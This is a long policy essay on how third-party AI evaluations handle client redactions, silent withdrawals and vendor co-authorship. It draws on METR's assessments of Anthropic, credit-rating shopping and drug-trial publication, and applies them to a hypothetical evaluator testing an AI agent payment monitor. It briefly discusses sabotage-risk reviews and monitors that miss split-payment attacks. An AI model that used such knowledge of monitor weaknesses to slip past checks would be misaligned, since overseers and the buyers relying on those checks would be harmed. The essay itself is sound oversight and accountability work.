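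METR had a different role that October, when it reviewed a report Anthropic had written about the risk of sabotage by its own models (METR, 2025). Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could compare them and discuss the redactions in its review. METR also obtained other non-public evidence, in writing and in conversation. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) used a similar arrangement for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. Under this arrangement, an outsider could check the company's removals on the public's behalf. When the evaluator writes the report, as Oldmere does, nobody has that role unless the parties appoint someone.

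The Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 took away the companies' power to approve publication but let them redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR first wrote a private report for each of the four participants. Each company then approved the facts that METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. METR told readers that, apart from what it noted in the text, "there was no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions".

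That sentence left METR a lot of discretion. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgement. Companies removed several interesting supporting details without any change to the statement. METR also disclosed that it had set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

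Readers know about these compromises only because METR was unusually frank about them. But an evaluator that needs the client's goodwill is poorly placed to decide which of the client's removals deserve a mention. Reporting the total number of removals would have avoided that judgement. Buyers of safety products would also have particular reason to object to the last compromise, since many of them read evaluations to compare products.

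Under its current approach to risk assessment, set out on 14 October 2026, METR can now disclose whether a company used its redaction rights and whether any finding depends significantly on what the company removed. These are the two most important facts, but they don't show how much the company removed or who had the final say.

The statements METR published under this approach on 5 November differ in how much detail they give. In its review of part of Anthropic's August risk report, METR told readers that the text described every redaction important to its conclusions. Someone who read only that statement could not tell how many passages Anthropic had removed. METR gave a much fuller account in the other report it published that day.

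### The November 2026 assessment of Anthropic

That other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. The team reviewed benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, and data on training, computing power and staffing.

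Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR could not freely examine Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR had not asked to try the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on that question, so there was no finding to redact. METR disclosed the change, which a statement covering only deleted text would have missed.

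METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most, but not all, of the team held this view.

Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said the lower figure might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than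 other companies'.

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It let METR share its highest-level conclusions freely, but METR wrote at the top of the report that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers.

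METR added a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss included key intermediate measures, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better methods rather than more computing power). METR says the table and notes elsewhere in the report cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, but it found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing the information they protected. Oldmere and Tarnwick could reduce this problem by agreeing on how to label removed material before testing begins.

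This is a much better statement than the one in the Frontier Risk Report. Readers learn from it that the removals were large, who made them and why, and roughly what they covered. It also shows why a single answer about how much METR's findings depend on hidden evidence is not enough, because some depend on it far more than others.

| Finding | What readers can examine | What they must take on trust |
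|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores are rising 1.9 times as fast | The range of estimates and how they change with the assumptions | That the benchmark data are accurate |
| Models are improving about twice as fast overall | The benchmark analysis | The redacted evidence and the weight METR gave it |
| AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration | Interview remarks and staff polls | Some of the evidence METR used to compare explanations |
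| No clear bottleneck stands in the way | The conclusion | The detailed analysis of bottlenecks |

A statistician can use the published report to dispute the first finding, but outsiders can't use it to dispute the last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, treats the absence of bottlenecks as one of the report's central conclusions but regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Anyone who plans for further acceleration on that basis is relying mostly on METR's word.

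Some of the evidence that stayed public was also weak. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A redacted report can therefore leave readers with a striking number that the evaluator hardly relied on. Oldmere should tell readers how much weight it gave to each published result, especially if Tarnwick has removed a better one.

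Readers may also guess wrongly about what the hidden evidence shows. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the private case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. That may be right, but METR also cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. An evaluator should say whether the removed evidence strengthens or weakens the public case when it can do so without revealing the secret.

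Even a good statement will not reach everyone who hears the result. AP (2026) summarised the assessment in one sentence, saying that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The sentence left out the range of estimates and the redactions. Product buyers will often see only a single score in an advertisement. If Tarnwick quotes Oldmere's figures, the contract should require it to link to the full report and the statement summarising the redactions.

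### Why evaluators accept redactions

METR acknowledged that the redactions left the public relying on its judgement much more than would be ideal. The redactions also make METR's conflicts of interest more important. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. That was a sensible precaution, but sceptics can't repeat the analysis without the redacted evidence, so they have to trust the reviewer too.

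METR also noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. A redaction summary statement depends on the evaluator's candour, so the protections for future work in Oldmere's contract should cover a critical redaction statement as well as a bad score.

Anthropic's argument for the redactions has some force. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded in a post reported by AP that outsiders would find METR's work harder to check, but defended the redactions because the details had commercial value and could help rivals speed up. If rapid progress is dangerous, publishing the methods behind it could increase the danger. But Anthropic would also profit from keeping those methods secret, and readers cannot tell which reason decided any particular removal.

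The access gave the public evidence it would not otherwise have had. Mowshowitz argues that results from public models alone could still be read as one sudden jump in ability and otherwise steady progress. When the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models are included, that reading no longer fits, and the estimated acceleration rises from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if the report could not have been produced without them.

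It is hard to know whether Anthropic really required such broad redaction rights, because nobody outside can see what it would have offered under a narrower clause. Those rights may already be narrowing. The arrangement Anthropic announced in October limits redactions to predefined categories. Anthropic could remove anything non-public from the assessment published in November, but that work had begun in August, before the announcement. The next report under the narrower terms should show more clearly how much Anthropic needs to withhold.

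### Cotra's case for transparent evidence

Some of the pressure for fuller publication comes from inside METR. Six weeks before the assessment appeared, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. Cotra was writing about the risk that people lose control of AI. There are no settled methods for measuring that risk, and companies' claims about it are too vague to verify cleanly. So Cotra thinks evaluators should concentrate on producing new evidence, as scientists do, instead of certifying companies' claims. Readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but they could judge the difficult questions of interpretation for themselves.

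Cotra expects publication to have several benefits. AI companies could learn about each other's safety practices in enough detail to try them, which is legally and socially difficult to arrange in private. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from rapid progress, could take part in setting standards. Evaluators would also face scrutiny, so it would be harder for companies to get away with choosing a friendly one.

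The first benefit, which Cotra wants, is that companies learn from each other's evidence. This conflicts with Anthropic's reason for redacting, which was to keep other developers from learning from the evidence it removed. Both positions can be reasonable if they concern different facts. Showing competitors how to monitor their agents may make everyone safer, but showing them how to train models faster may not. The November assessment was an especially hard case because evidence that research is accelerating may also reveal how to accelerate it.

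Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff time rule out perfect transparency, but points to METR's report on the OpenAI incident of summer 2026 as an example of what is possible. The report described its methods but withheld the prompts and code, and Cotra believes that a careful reader can interpret it about as well as its authors can. OpenAI had the right to redact almost any non-public information from it, much as Anthropic did in the November assessment. Despite these similarly broad clauses, the OpenAI report was nearly complete by Cotra's account, while the November assessment lost most of its best evidence. This may be partly because an incident contains fewer secrets than a company's training methods. Still, an evaluator that signs such a clause cannot know in advance how complete a report it will be able to publish.

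The argument for heavy redaction is much weaker for a commercial safety product, whose test scores reveal little about how it works. If a vendor removed most of the evidence its evaluator found most informative, buyers would have to rely mostly on the evaluator's reputation. Cotra's point about judging evaluators applies fully to products, because buyers who can see how Oldmere designed its attacks can judge whether Oldmere is good at designing them.

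When a passage contains a real secret, the evaluator can often replace it with a more general description instead of deleting it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic published criticisms one of its own Claude models had made of an Anthropic risk assessment. One was that the company had fully redacted an especially informative incident when it could have published a more general account. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. Oldmere's statement could mark each removal as "replaced with a summary" or "deleted entirely", so that readers would notice if Tarnwick kept insisting on full deletion.

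The statement can also give a date when the removals expire. A detection rule that Tarnwick has replaced may no longer need protection after a year. Oldmere could keep the removed passages and publish them on that date unless Tarnwick showed that publication would still do harm. Oldmere would never publish any personal data in them.

### Readers who see the full report

When the public cannot see the evidence, someone else may be able to read it in confidence and report whether the public version is fair. METR did this for Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it said that exceeding two overall was plausible. From the private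 figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

A deletion mark would not have revealed this problem, because the public sentence was complete and arguably true. METR could tell that it sounded more certain than the private version only because METR had read both. Tarnwick's comments could make Oldmere's summary misleading in the same way, so a confidential reader should receive the original draft as well as the list of removals.

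Legislators are also possible readers. White, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, made the company's commercial case for redaction to the chair of a House of Commons committee. That case is stronger against publication than against a confidential reading, because a parliamentary committee does not build competing models. A company would still have reason to worry about leaks, and would want to agree beforehand whether the committee could publish what it received. The committee would also need technical advisers to understand training data and forecasts.

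Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full METR report and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would not depend on the company's goodwill, but it might make companies more reluctant to share documents with evaluators, since Congress could later obtain anything they shared.

A payments monitor is unlikely to attract a parliamentary inquiry, so Oldmere and Tarnwick would have to choose their own confidential reader. A competitor of Tarnwick would be unsuitable. An insurer that covers losses from AI agents would suit the role, because it has the expertise to question a detection rate and loses money if the rate is wrong. The parties should name the reader before testing starts and show it the original draft, the removal requests and Oldmere's answers to them.

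The insurer could then publish a short note on whether the redaction summary is accurate and whether the full evidence supports Oldmere's conclusions. It could not explain its reasons in detail without revealing the secrets, so buyers would still have to take a favourable note on trust. But they would no longer depend on Oldmere alone, and if the insurer disagreed with Oldmere, they would know to ask Tarnwick for the missing evidence before buying.

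## Handling a client that leaves early

A redaction summary statement accompanies a report, so if Tarnwick leaves before publication and the contract requires Oldmere to keep the departure confidential, buyers see neither. METR accepted this risk in its 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company could leave silently until it approved some of its non-public information for the public report.

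The deadline for leaving fell after METR had written its private reports, so a company could read the findings about itself before deciding whether to stay. A company's exit would also have changed how readers saw the other companies, because the public report drew conclusions about the whole industry. If the developer with the weakest monitoring had left, the remaining evidence would have made the industry look safer.

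METR let companies leave the pilot partway because its work depends on strong relationships with them. In return, it got more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in its earlier evaluations. But it acknowledged that any company could have left for any reason, and that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". It wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what the assessor and the public must learn. One reader commented under METR's post, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." This fairly describes work on unreleased models, but it is less true of a monitor that anyone can buy.

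### What an exit can hide at each stage

If Tarnwick leaves before testing starts, Oldmere has no result to hide. Tarnwick may have an innocent reason, such as a budget cut or a decision to stop selling the monitor. But it has seen the test plan by then, so it could have run similar tests itself, found that the monitor misses most split payments, and withdrawn. A silent exit can also hide a refusal, such as Tarnwick declining to supply customer logs that Oldmere asked for.

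A client that leaves after interim results can hide flaws that testing has already found and flaws it has yet to find. Suppose Oldmere, the evaluator, has tried 50 of its 500 split payments and the monitor caught 11. The true catch rate is then probably between 13% and 35%, which is enough to tell a buyer that the monitor misses most of them. If Tarnwick, the client, leaves now, buyers lose that finding and the results of every remaining test. Those tests might have shown that the monitor ignores refunds, a flaw neither party knew about.

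At the draft stage, Tarnwick knows every score and can hide the whole result. It also keeps a detailed list of its product's weaknesses, which it gets without paying if the fee is due only on publication.

### How bond issuers shop for ratings

Companies that sell bonds have long had a similar choice. A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay. Agencies once sold their ratings to investors, but in the late twentieth century they began charging the bond's issuer instead (the issuer-pays model). Karimov, Kara and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Regulatory Changes on Rating Shopping and Rating Catering Behavior*, explain that ratings strongly influence the price of a new security, so an agency has a reason to please the issuer and keep its business.

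Mortgage securities gave issuers the best opportunity to shop for ratings. A bank pooled home loans and sold claims on the repayments in slices called tranches, with the safest slice paid first. Before hiring a rating agency, the bank could ask several to review the pool. An investigation by New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, found that the agencies charged nothing for these reviews and typically earned a fee only if the bank chose them for the final rating (Mondo Visione, *Attorney General Cuomo Announces Landmark Reform Agreements*, 2008). Banks could therefore hire whichever agency offered the best rating. Tarnwick would be doing the same if it collected drafts from three evaluators and silently withdrew from two.

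Shopping for ratings can inflate them even when every agency is honest. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, describe a model by Skreta and Veldkamp in which each agency reports its unbiased estimate, yet the disclosed ratings of complex assets can still be biased because the agencies disagree and the issuer can choose which ratings to disclose. Suppose a monitor deserves a score of 60, and three evaluators make independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of their three scores will average about 62. If the product is harder to measure and the standard deviation is 10 points, the highest score will average about 68. Agent monitors have no agreed method of measurement, so they probably belong with the complex assets.

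In Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro's model, a rating agency weighs the value of inflating a client's rating against the expected damage to its reputation. Karimov and colleagues note that in this model agencies are more likely to inflate ratings in a boom, when investors are more trusting and an agency is less likely to be caught. Competition also makes rating inflation worse, because a disappointed client can go elsewhere. For Oldmere, this means Tarnwick's power to leave can soften a report even if Tarnwick stays to the end.

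### What the rating studies found

Benmelech and Dlugosz looked for signs of ratings shopping in 30,499 tranches. After allowing for the year of issue and the type of security, they found that tranches with a single rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded, and 13.8 points more likely among AAA tranches, which is consistent with shopping. Without those adjustments, the pattern was reversed. By January 2008, agencies had downgraded 13% of the tranches that started with one rating and 22% of those with three, possibly because complex securities needed more ratings and were easier to misjudge.

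They also describe how one agency's lenient assumption could attract business. S&P assumed no correlation between companies in different industries in its model for securities backed by corporate debt. In December 2005, S&P updated its criteria and put tranches from 18 deals on a watch list. S&P alone had rated 14 of those deals.

Even so, shopping explains only part of the collapse in ratings. More than 80% of the tranches had two or three ratings, which made it harder for issuers to hide a bad one. Benmelech and Dlugosz also blame statistical models that underestimated how many borrowers would default together.

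Other studies disagree about how much shopping there was. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, examined collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from pools of other debts. AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one, the opposite of what pure shopping would produce. Agencies had also raised ratings beyond what their own models supported when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. This practice, called catering, fits the kind of pressure that Bolton and colleagues described.

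*Tiebreaker* (Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann, 2009) found no support for ratings shopping in ordinary corporate bonds. Companies seemed to seek an extra rating mainly for regulatory purposes. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* did find it in that market, most strongly among complex bonds. Agencies that tended to favour a company were more likely to rate its new bonds, and issuers often delayed less favourable ratings until after the sale. Investors partly protected themselves by demanding higher yields.

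### Attempts to stop rating shopping

In June 2008 S&P, Moody's and Fitch agreed with Cuomo to charge for initial reviews whether or not the bank hired them. They also agreed to disclose every deal they received for review, so that investors could see which agencies a bank had approached and then dropped. The agreements ran for 42 months and covered only non-prime mortgage securities, according to American Banker's *Rating Agencies Enter Into Cooperation Agreement*. Rhode reported in *An agency for change* that critics said the agreements did not address the central problem, because agencies would still take money for their ratings.

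The agreements came when few new deals were being issued, so it is hard to tell whether charging for initial reviews reduced shopping. Benmelech and Dlugosz count 47,055 new structured tranches in 2006 but only 6,644 in the first nine months of 2008.

The European Union also requires agencies to disclose every issuer or security they receive for an initial review or preliminary rating, even if no final rating follows. For years, investors could hardly use the resulting lists. ESMA's *Guidelines on Disclosure Requirements for Initial Reviews and Preliminary Ratings* (2021), a consultation paper from the EU's securities regulator, found that agencies disagreed about what counted as a preliminary rating. Agencies also published different details at different times, in scattered places and sometimes behind a registration page. ESMA itself could not measure how common ratings shopping was.

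ESMA's final *Guidelines on Disclosure Requirements for Initial Reviews and Preliminary Ratings* (2022) set common rules from July 2022. Even an informal review counts if the agency uses its normal rating symbols and indicates what public rating it would give. Agencies publish their lists on the first Wednesday of each month and keep each entry for five years. Each entry names the issuer or security and gives the date of the review, but not the rating. Agencies still use this format, including EthiFinance Ratings (2026) for its January list.

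An agency may delay an entry for confidentiality until up to 30 days after the end of the month in which a competitor publishes a rating. In ESMA's example, an agency reviews a security on 15 March, a competitor rates it on 25 May, and the entry appears in July. One respondent to the consultation pointed out that investors may have bought the security by then. If no competitor ever publishes a rating, the guidelines set no deadline for a delayed entry. An evaluator that copied this rule could keep Tarnwick's withdrawal secret indefinitely if Tarnwick never went to another evaluator.

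Another EU reform required at least two published ratings for each structured security. Karimov and colleagues studied 12,469 European tranches to see whether investors still suspected ratings shopping after the reform. Before 2008, tranches with several ratings paid about 19% less interest over the benchmark than similar tranches with one. After 2013 that difference had largely disappeared. But tranches with three ratings still paid about 26% less than those with two, up from 22% before the crisis. Karimov and colleagues think investors may suspect that an issuer with two ratings has hidden a third. Investors may also value the extra information. The study ends in 2018, so it cannot show whether ESMA's clearer lists helped.

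The United States tried to make it easier for credit rating agencies to rate securities without being hired. An early version of the rule, reproduced by vLex, would have barred an agency from issuing an issuer-paid rating of a structured product unless the issuer's information was shared more widely. The final rule gave other agencies access to that information so they could publish unsolicited ratings. *SEC Issues Annual Staff Reports on Credit Rating Agencies* summarises a finding that some agencies had begun to publish unsolicited commentary on competitors' ratings, which is useful but less than a full rating. According to the law firm Orrick, SEC staff were still considering changes to the programme in December 2012, along with proposals to assign agencies to deals or pay them differently.

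### Drug trials that stop early

Nancy Olivieri's dispute with the drug company Apotex shows what can happen when the client ends the work. Olivieri was testing the iron-removing drug deferiprone at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. She came to believe it was losing its effect in some patients and wanted to warn them. In May 1996 Apotex ended her trials and threatened legal action if she gave the warning. One of her contracts kept the trial's information secret for a year after the agreement ended, unless Apotex consented to its release.

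Olivieri told her patients anyway and published her findings in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1998. Apotex disputed them, and regulators later approved the drug in Europe and the United States. But an inquiry commissioned by the Canadian Association of University Teachers largely sided with Olivieri in 2001. Other doctors could judge the disagreement only after the findings were public. Oldmere's rights to publish and to warn people must therefore both survive Tarnwick's exit.

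Most trials that stop early do so for more ordinary reasons. Speich, Taji Heravi and colleagues (2025), in *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials*, followed 347 trials that ethics committees in four countries had approved in 2016. Investigators stopped 108 of them early, nearly half because they could not recruit enough patients. After about eight and a half years, 34 of the 108 (31%) had no public results, compared with 15% of the other trials.

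Narrower studies that counted only journal articles often found larger gaps in publication between discontinued and completed trials. *Analysis of the discontinuation and nonpublication of neurooncological randomized clinical trials* found articles for 7 of 57 discontinued trials and 65 of 82 completed ones. In trials on broken arms and legs, *Rates of discontinuation and non-publication* found articles for 12 of 57 discontinued trials and 59 of 85 completed ones. The gap was smaller in *Discontinuation and nonpublication analysis of chronic pain randomized controlled trials*, which found articles for 59 of 112 discontinued trials and 221 of 296 completed ones.

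These figures do not show that sponsors were hiding unfavorable results. In the study by Speich and colleagues, all 12 trials that stopped because the treatment seemed unlikely to work had public results, as did five of the six that stopped because of harm. Reporting was worst among the 13 that stopped for "organizational or strategic reasons", seven of which had no public results. The numbers are small, but they suggest that it is worth asking for more detail when a client gives a vague reason for leaving.

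Public registration has made missing results easier to notice. *Nonregistration, discontinuation, and nonpublication of randomized trials*, an earlier paper from the same team, reports that medical journal editors began in 2005 to require registration before a trial enrolled its first patient. Laws in Europe and North America later required registration and public results. Results were available for 59% of trials approved between 2000 and 2003, compared with 80% of those approved in 2016. The share of trials that stopped early barely changed, from 28% in the earlier period to 31% in the later one. Registration may not have caused all the improvement, because the later study added British trials and other practices changed too.

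A register is more useful if it also holds results. Of the 98 trials from 2016 that never reached a journal, 80 were registered, so anyone could see that they existed. Only 27 had results in a registry, and companies sponsored 26 of those. Results were public for 92% of industry-sponsored trials and 66% of other trials. Commercial sponsors can therefore have a good reporting record when the rules require them to report.

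### Terms for an AI evaluation

Oldmere should announce the evaluation in a public register before running any tests, so that buyers can tell a withdrawn product from an untested one. The entry should name both parties, the product and its version, the planned test categories and the date results are due. If that date passes without a report, the register should mark the evaluation as overdue.

The European experience suggests several rules for a register. All evaluators should use the same one, or clients will prefer evaluators that don't. A trade body such as the AI Evaluator Forum could run it and require its members to take part. A "trial run" that gives the client a score should count as the start of an evaluation, because otherwise Tarnwick could ask for a preview and then decide whether to begin. The entry for an unreleased product can stay sealed until launch, but it needs a fixed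 opening date in case the product never launches.

If Tarnwick leaves, Oldmere should publish a short notice that states what happened without guessing at the motive:

Tarnwick withdrew on 3 June, citing a change in product strategy. By then, Oldmere had completed two of its three planned tests, and Tarnwick had seen the results of both.

The notice should include the stage at which the vendor left, because readers should not treat a vendor that left before testing like one that had read an unfavorable draft. It should also record whether Oldmere caused the problem, for example by missing its own deadlines, so that a vendor can leave a badly run evaluation without looking guilty.

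Fees due on exit are fair but will not stop many vendors from leaving. If Oldmere charges $50,000 and a bad report would cost Tarnwick a $400,000 contract, Tarnwick still gains by paying the fee and leaving. The main benefit is that Oldmere has less reason to soften an interim result if it gets paid either way. The fee should depend on how much work Oldmere has done, since charging the full amount on the first day would penalize clients whose plans changed for innocent reasons.

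| When Tarnwick leaves | Fee due | What Oldmere publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing | Preparation costs | The register entry, marked "withdrawn before testing" |
| After interim results | Completed tests and the time to write them up | The withdrawal notice and the results of completed tests |
| At the draft stage | The full fee | The full report, after the usual review |

Giving Oldmere the right to publish completed work protects readers best. Oldmere no longer needs Tarnwick's help by the draft stage, so Tarnwick should be able to remove its staff's names from the report but not the findings. The contract should let Oldmere keep its data after Tarnwick leaves, and the normal limits on redaction should still apply.

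Interim results need more care. A monitor that catches half of all attacks has about a 6% chance of catching fewer than 20 of the first 50. If Tarnwick left because of such a low score, publishing it would make the monitor look worse than it is. Oldmere can avoid most such cases by keeping scores to itself until each test is complete, while telling Tarnwick at once about configuration errors and urgent dangers. If Tarnwick leaves in the middle of a test, Oldmere should be allowed to finish it on the copy it already has. If it cannot finish, it should leave out the score or publish it with the number of cases tested and a clear warning.

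### Whether fewer clients would take part

Some vendors will refuse to sign these terms. The loss to readers may be smaller than it seems, because a vendor that would have left silently after a bad result would never have let them see it. Losing a good vendor that fears an unfair test is more serious. Customers also lose if a vendor avoids testing and never learns about a flaw it could have fixed.

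Drug companies kept running trials after registration became normal, and they sponsored about half of the trials in the 2016 sample. This is only weak reassurance for AI evaluations, because a drug company needs trials to get its product approved, while Tarnwick can sell its monitor without an outside test. Banks and insurers could give vendors some of that incentive by asking for a register entry before they buy.

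Oldmere can also make the terms easier to accept by letting vendors leave with little penalty before testing starts and by printing their replies beside its findings. Vendors that only want to find flaws in their products can still choose a private test at the start. If Tarnwick later wants a public score, the new register entry should mention the earlier private test. Otherwise, private testing would give vendors another way to seek a favorable score.

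Silent exit is easier to defend in a first pilot with frontier developers, since the alternative may be no access. Even then, an evaluator could publish how many companies started and how many left, without naming them, though readers might guess which ones left if only a handful could have taken part. There are more guardrail vendors, so an evaluator that tests 20 in a year could report that six withdrew, four of them after seeing results, with much less risk of identifying any client.

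## Sharing authorship without sharing control of the findings

Suppose Tarnwick stays to the end and asks Oldmere to list two Tarnwick engineers among the report's authors. The request may be reasonable, since the engineers may have done much of the work to find out why the monitor failed. But an author has a say over every sentence, including the ones that a narrow redaction clause would protect. Drug companies and academic doctors have published trials together for decades, and researchers have studied who controls the results.

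### What a vendor's signature adds and costs

Tarnwick's engineers know which settings matter and which failures have an innocent cause. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives examples of how much this knowledge can change a result. Evaluators test a frontier model inside a harness, meaning the prompts, tools and control software that let it carry out a task. GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the harness preserved the important parts of earlier steps. An evaluator who didn't know this would have underestimated the model.

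The motive behind such advice is different in a product test. A frontier developer that helps evaluators get the most out of a model is helping them find dangerous abilities, although it may also want to look capable. Tarnwick's advice, by contrast, will usually make its monitor look safer. Oldmere can reasonably follow that advice if Tarnwick gives it to every customer.

An engineer who has to sign the report has a good reason to check it closely, and one who has traced a failure with Oldmere can start repairing it sooner. Oldmere could get much of this help from a configuration check and a right to correct factual errors. Authorship adds public credit, which may persuade a good engineer to spend three weeks on the evaluation instead of an afternoon.

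The main drawback of requiring every author's consent is that it gives each author a veto. Two engineers who work for Tarnwick in effect share one veto, because their employer can tell both to refuse.

Tarnwick can also soften the wording without refusing anything. If its engineers suggest saying that buyers "will get the best results from the monitor as part of a layered defence", Oldmere might accept that in place of its blunter warning so that it can publish before the test goes out of date. Readers would not know whether they were reading Oldmere's judgement or Tarnwick's.

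### Who controls a jointly written drug trial

In a typical industry-funded trial, a company contracts academic doctors to recruit and treat the patients, and its own employees often co-author the article with them. Control of the article depends on who holds the data, who analyses it, who writes the draft and who approves its submission to a journal.

The company that sponsors a clinical trial usually holds the data. Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021), in *Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, used freedom of information requests to get the protocols (detailed plans) and related documents for 42 trials that Danish ethics committees had approved in 2012 and 2013. Industry fully sponsored 32 of them. The company owned all the data in 19 of those, and the documents left ownership unclear in the other 13. An academic author may therefore have to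 ask the company for the evidence behind their own article.

Company staff often do the analysis too. *Collaboration between academics and industry in clinical trials* (Rasmussen, Bero and colleagues, 2018) examined 200 fully industry-funded trials with at least one academic author. Academics helped analyse the data in only 79 of them, according to *Academics often excluded from analysis of industry funded trials* (Research Professional News, 2018). Newer trials look similar. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) studied the 600 most-cited trials published since 2019. Industry analysts worked on 280 of them and did the whole analysis in 125.

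Readers can learn little from an author list about who controlled the findings. Siena and colleagues found 354 trials with industry employees as authors, but an employee was the first author of only 27. A reader who looks only at the first author will usually see an academic, even if the company produced all the numbers in the article.

Industry guidance gives the authors control of the draft. Springer Health+'s *How to Publish Research* summarises *Good Publication Practice 2022*, under which a professional writer must take direction from the authors before preparing even an outline. The sponsor may review drafts for accuracy, regulatory compliance and intellectual property. If comments conflict, the authors and contributors should reach consensus through discussion. This doesn't settle what happens if they can't agree, and a company that dislikes a result can usually wait longer than an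 academic who needs a publication.

Some contracts go further and let the company decide. In 13 of the 42 Danish trials, the doctors had to comply with the company's comments on the article, while in another 14 they could ignore them. The company could delay publication in 21 of the trials.

Academics have mixed views of these arrangements. In *Shining a light on industry collaboration*, Rasmussen and Lundh (2018) recalled colleagues who accepted industry money and then discovered that the funder ran every research meeting and essentially made the decisions. Another academic, who had worked on many such trials, said that before signing he or she considered only what the researcher or the institution would gain, and relied on committees to keep the research honest. Rasmussen and colleagues also surveyed 80 academics, who saw the collaboration as beneficial, although some reported a loss of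 academic freedom, according to The Scientist's *Industry partners extensively involved in trials they fund*. An evaluator could have the same experience with a vendor whose engineers are helpful until the evaluation produces a bad result.

### Publication clauses in trial protocols

Gøtzsche and colleagues (2006) compared trial protocols from two Danish ethics committees with the articles that followed. They looked at 44 industry-initiated trials approved in 1994 and 1995, and 44 approved in 2004. The protocols limited the doctors' right to publish in 40 of the earlier trials and 41 of the later ones. Companies could have prevented publication in half of the trials. None of the articles from the earlier group mentioned the limits.

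That study was small and covered one country. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) examined 647 protocols with industry involvement that six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada approved between 2000 and 2003. Of these, 456 mentioned an agreement about publication, and in 393 of those (86%) the company could reject articles or at least review them first.

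The 86% figure includes trials with a right to review the paper as well as trials with a right to reject it, so it isn't the share with a veto. Kasenda and colleagues had planned to count the two rights separately, but merged them because the wording of many protocols was so ambiguous. A right to read a draft and comment is harmless compared with a right to stop it. The Danish trials from 2012 and 2013 show the difference better, because Paludan-Müller and colleagues recorded whether doctors had to obey the comments, and found that they did in just under a third of the trials.

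Companies had much more control over publication when they were formally responsible for the trial. Among protocols with a publication agreement, the company could review or reject articles in 92% of the trials it sponsored itself, but in only 26% of those that academic investigators sponsored with some industry support. This suggests that an evaluator that accepts a vendor's help can keep much more freedom if it remains formally responsible for the evaluation.

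Kasenda and colleagues then checked whether the published articles disclosed these agreements. They found articles for 268 trials whose agreements they had been able to read, and 197 of those articles did not mention the agreement. In another 25, the authors suggested that they were free to publish, but the protocols for 18 of these recorded a restriction. Only six of the 268 trials had both an article and a protocol indicating that the authors were free to publish, and no company employee among those authors.

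Employees can also influence an article by co-authoring it, even without a publication clause. Of 37 articles whose authors reported unrestricted publication rights, 14 had at least one industry employee as a co-author. A statement that the client had no veto is therefore incomplete if the client's staff helped write the conclusions.

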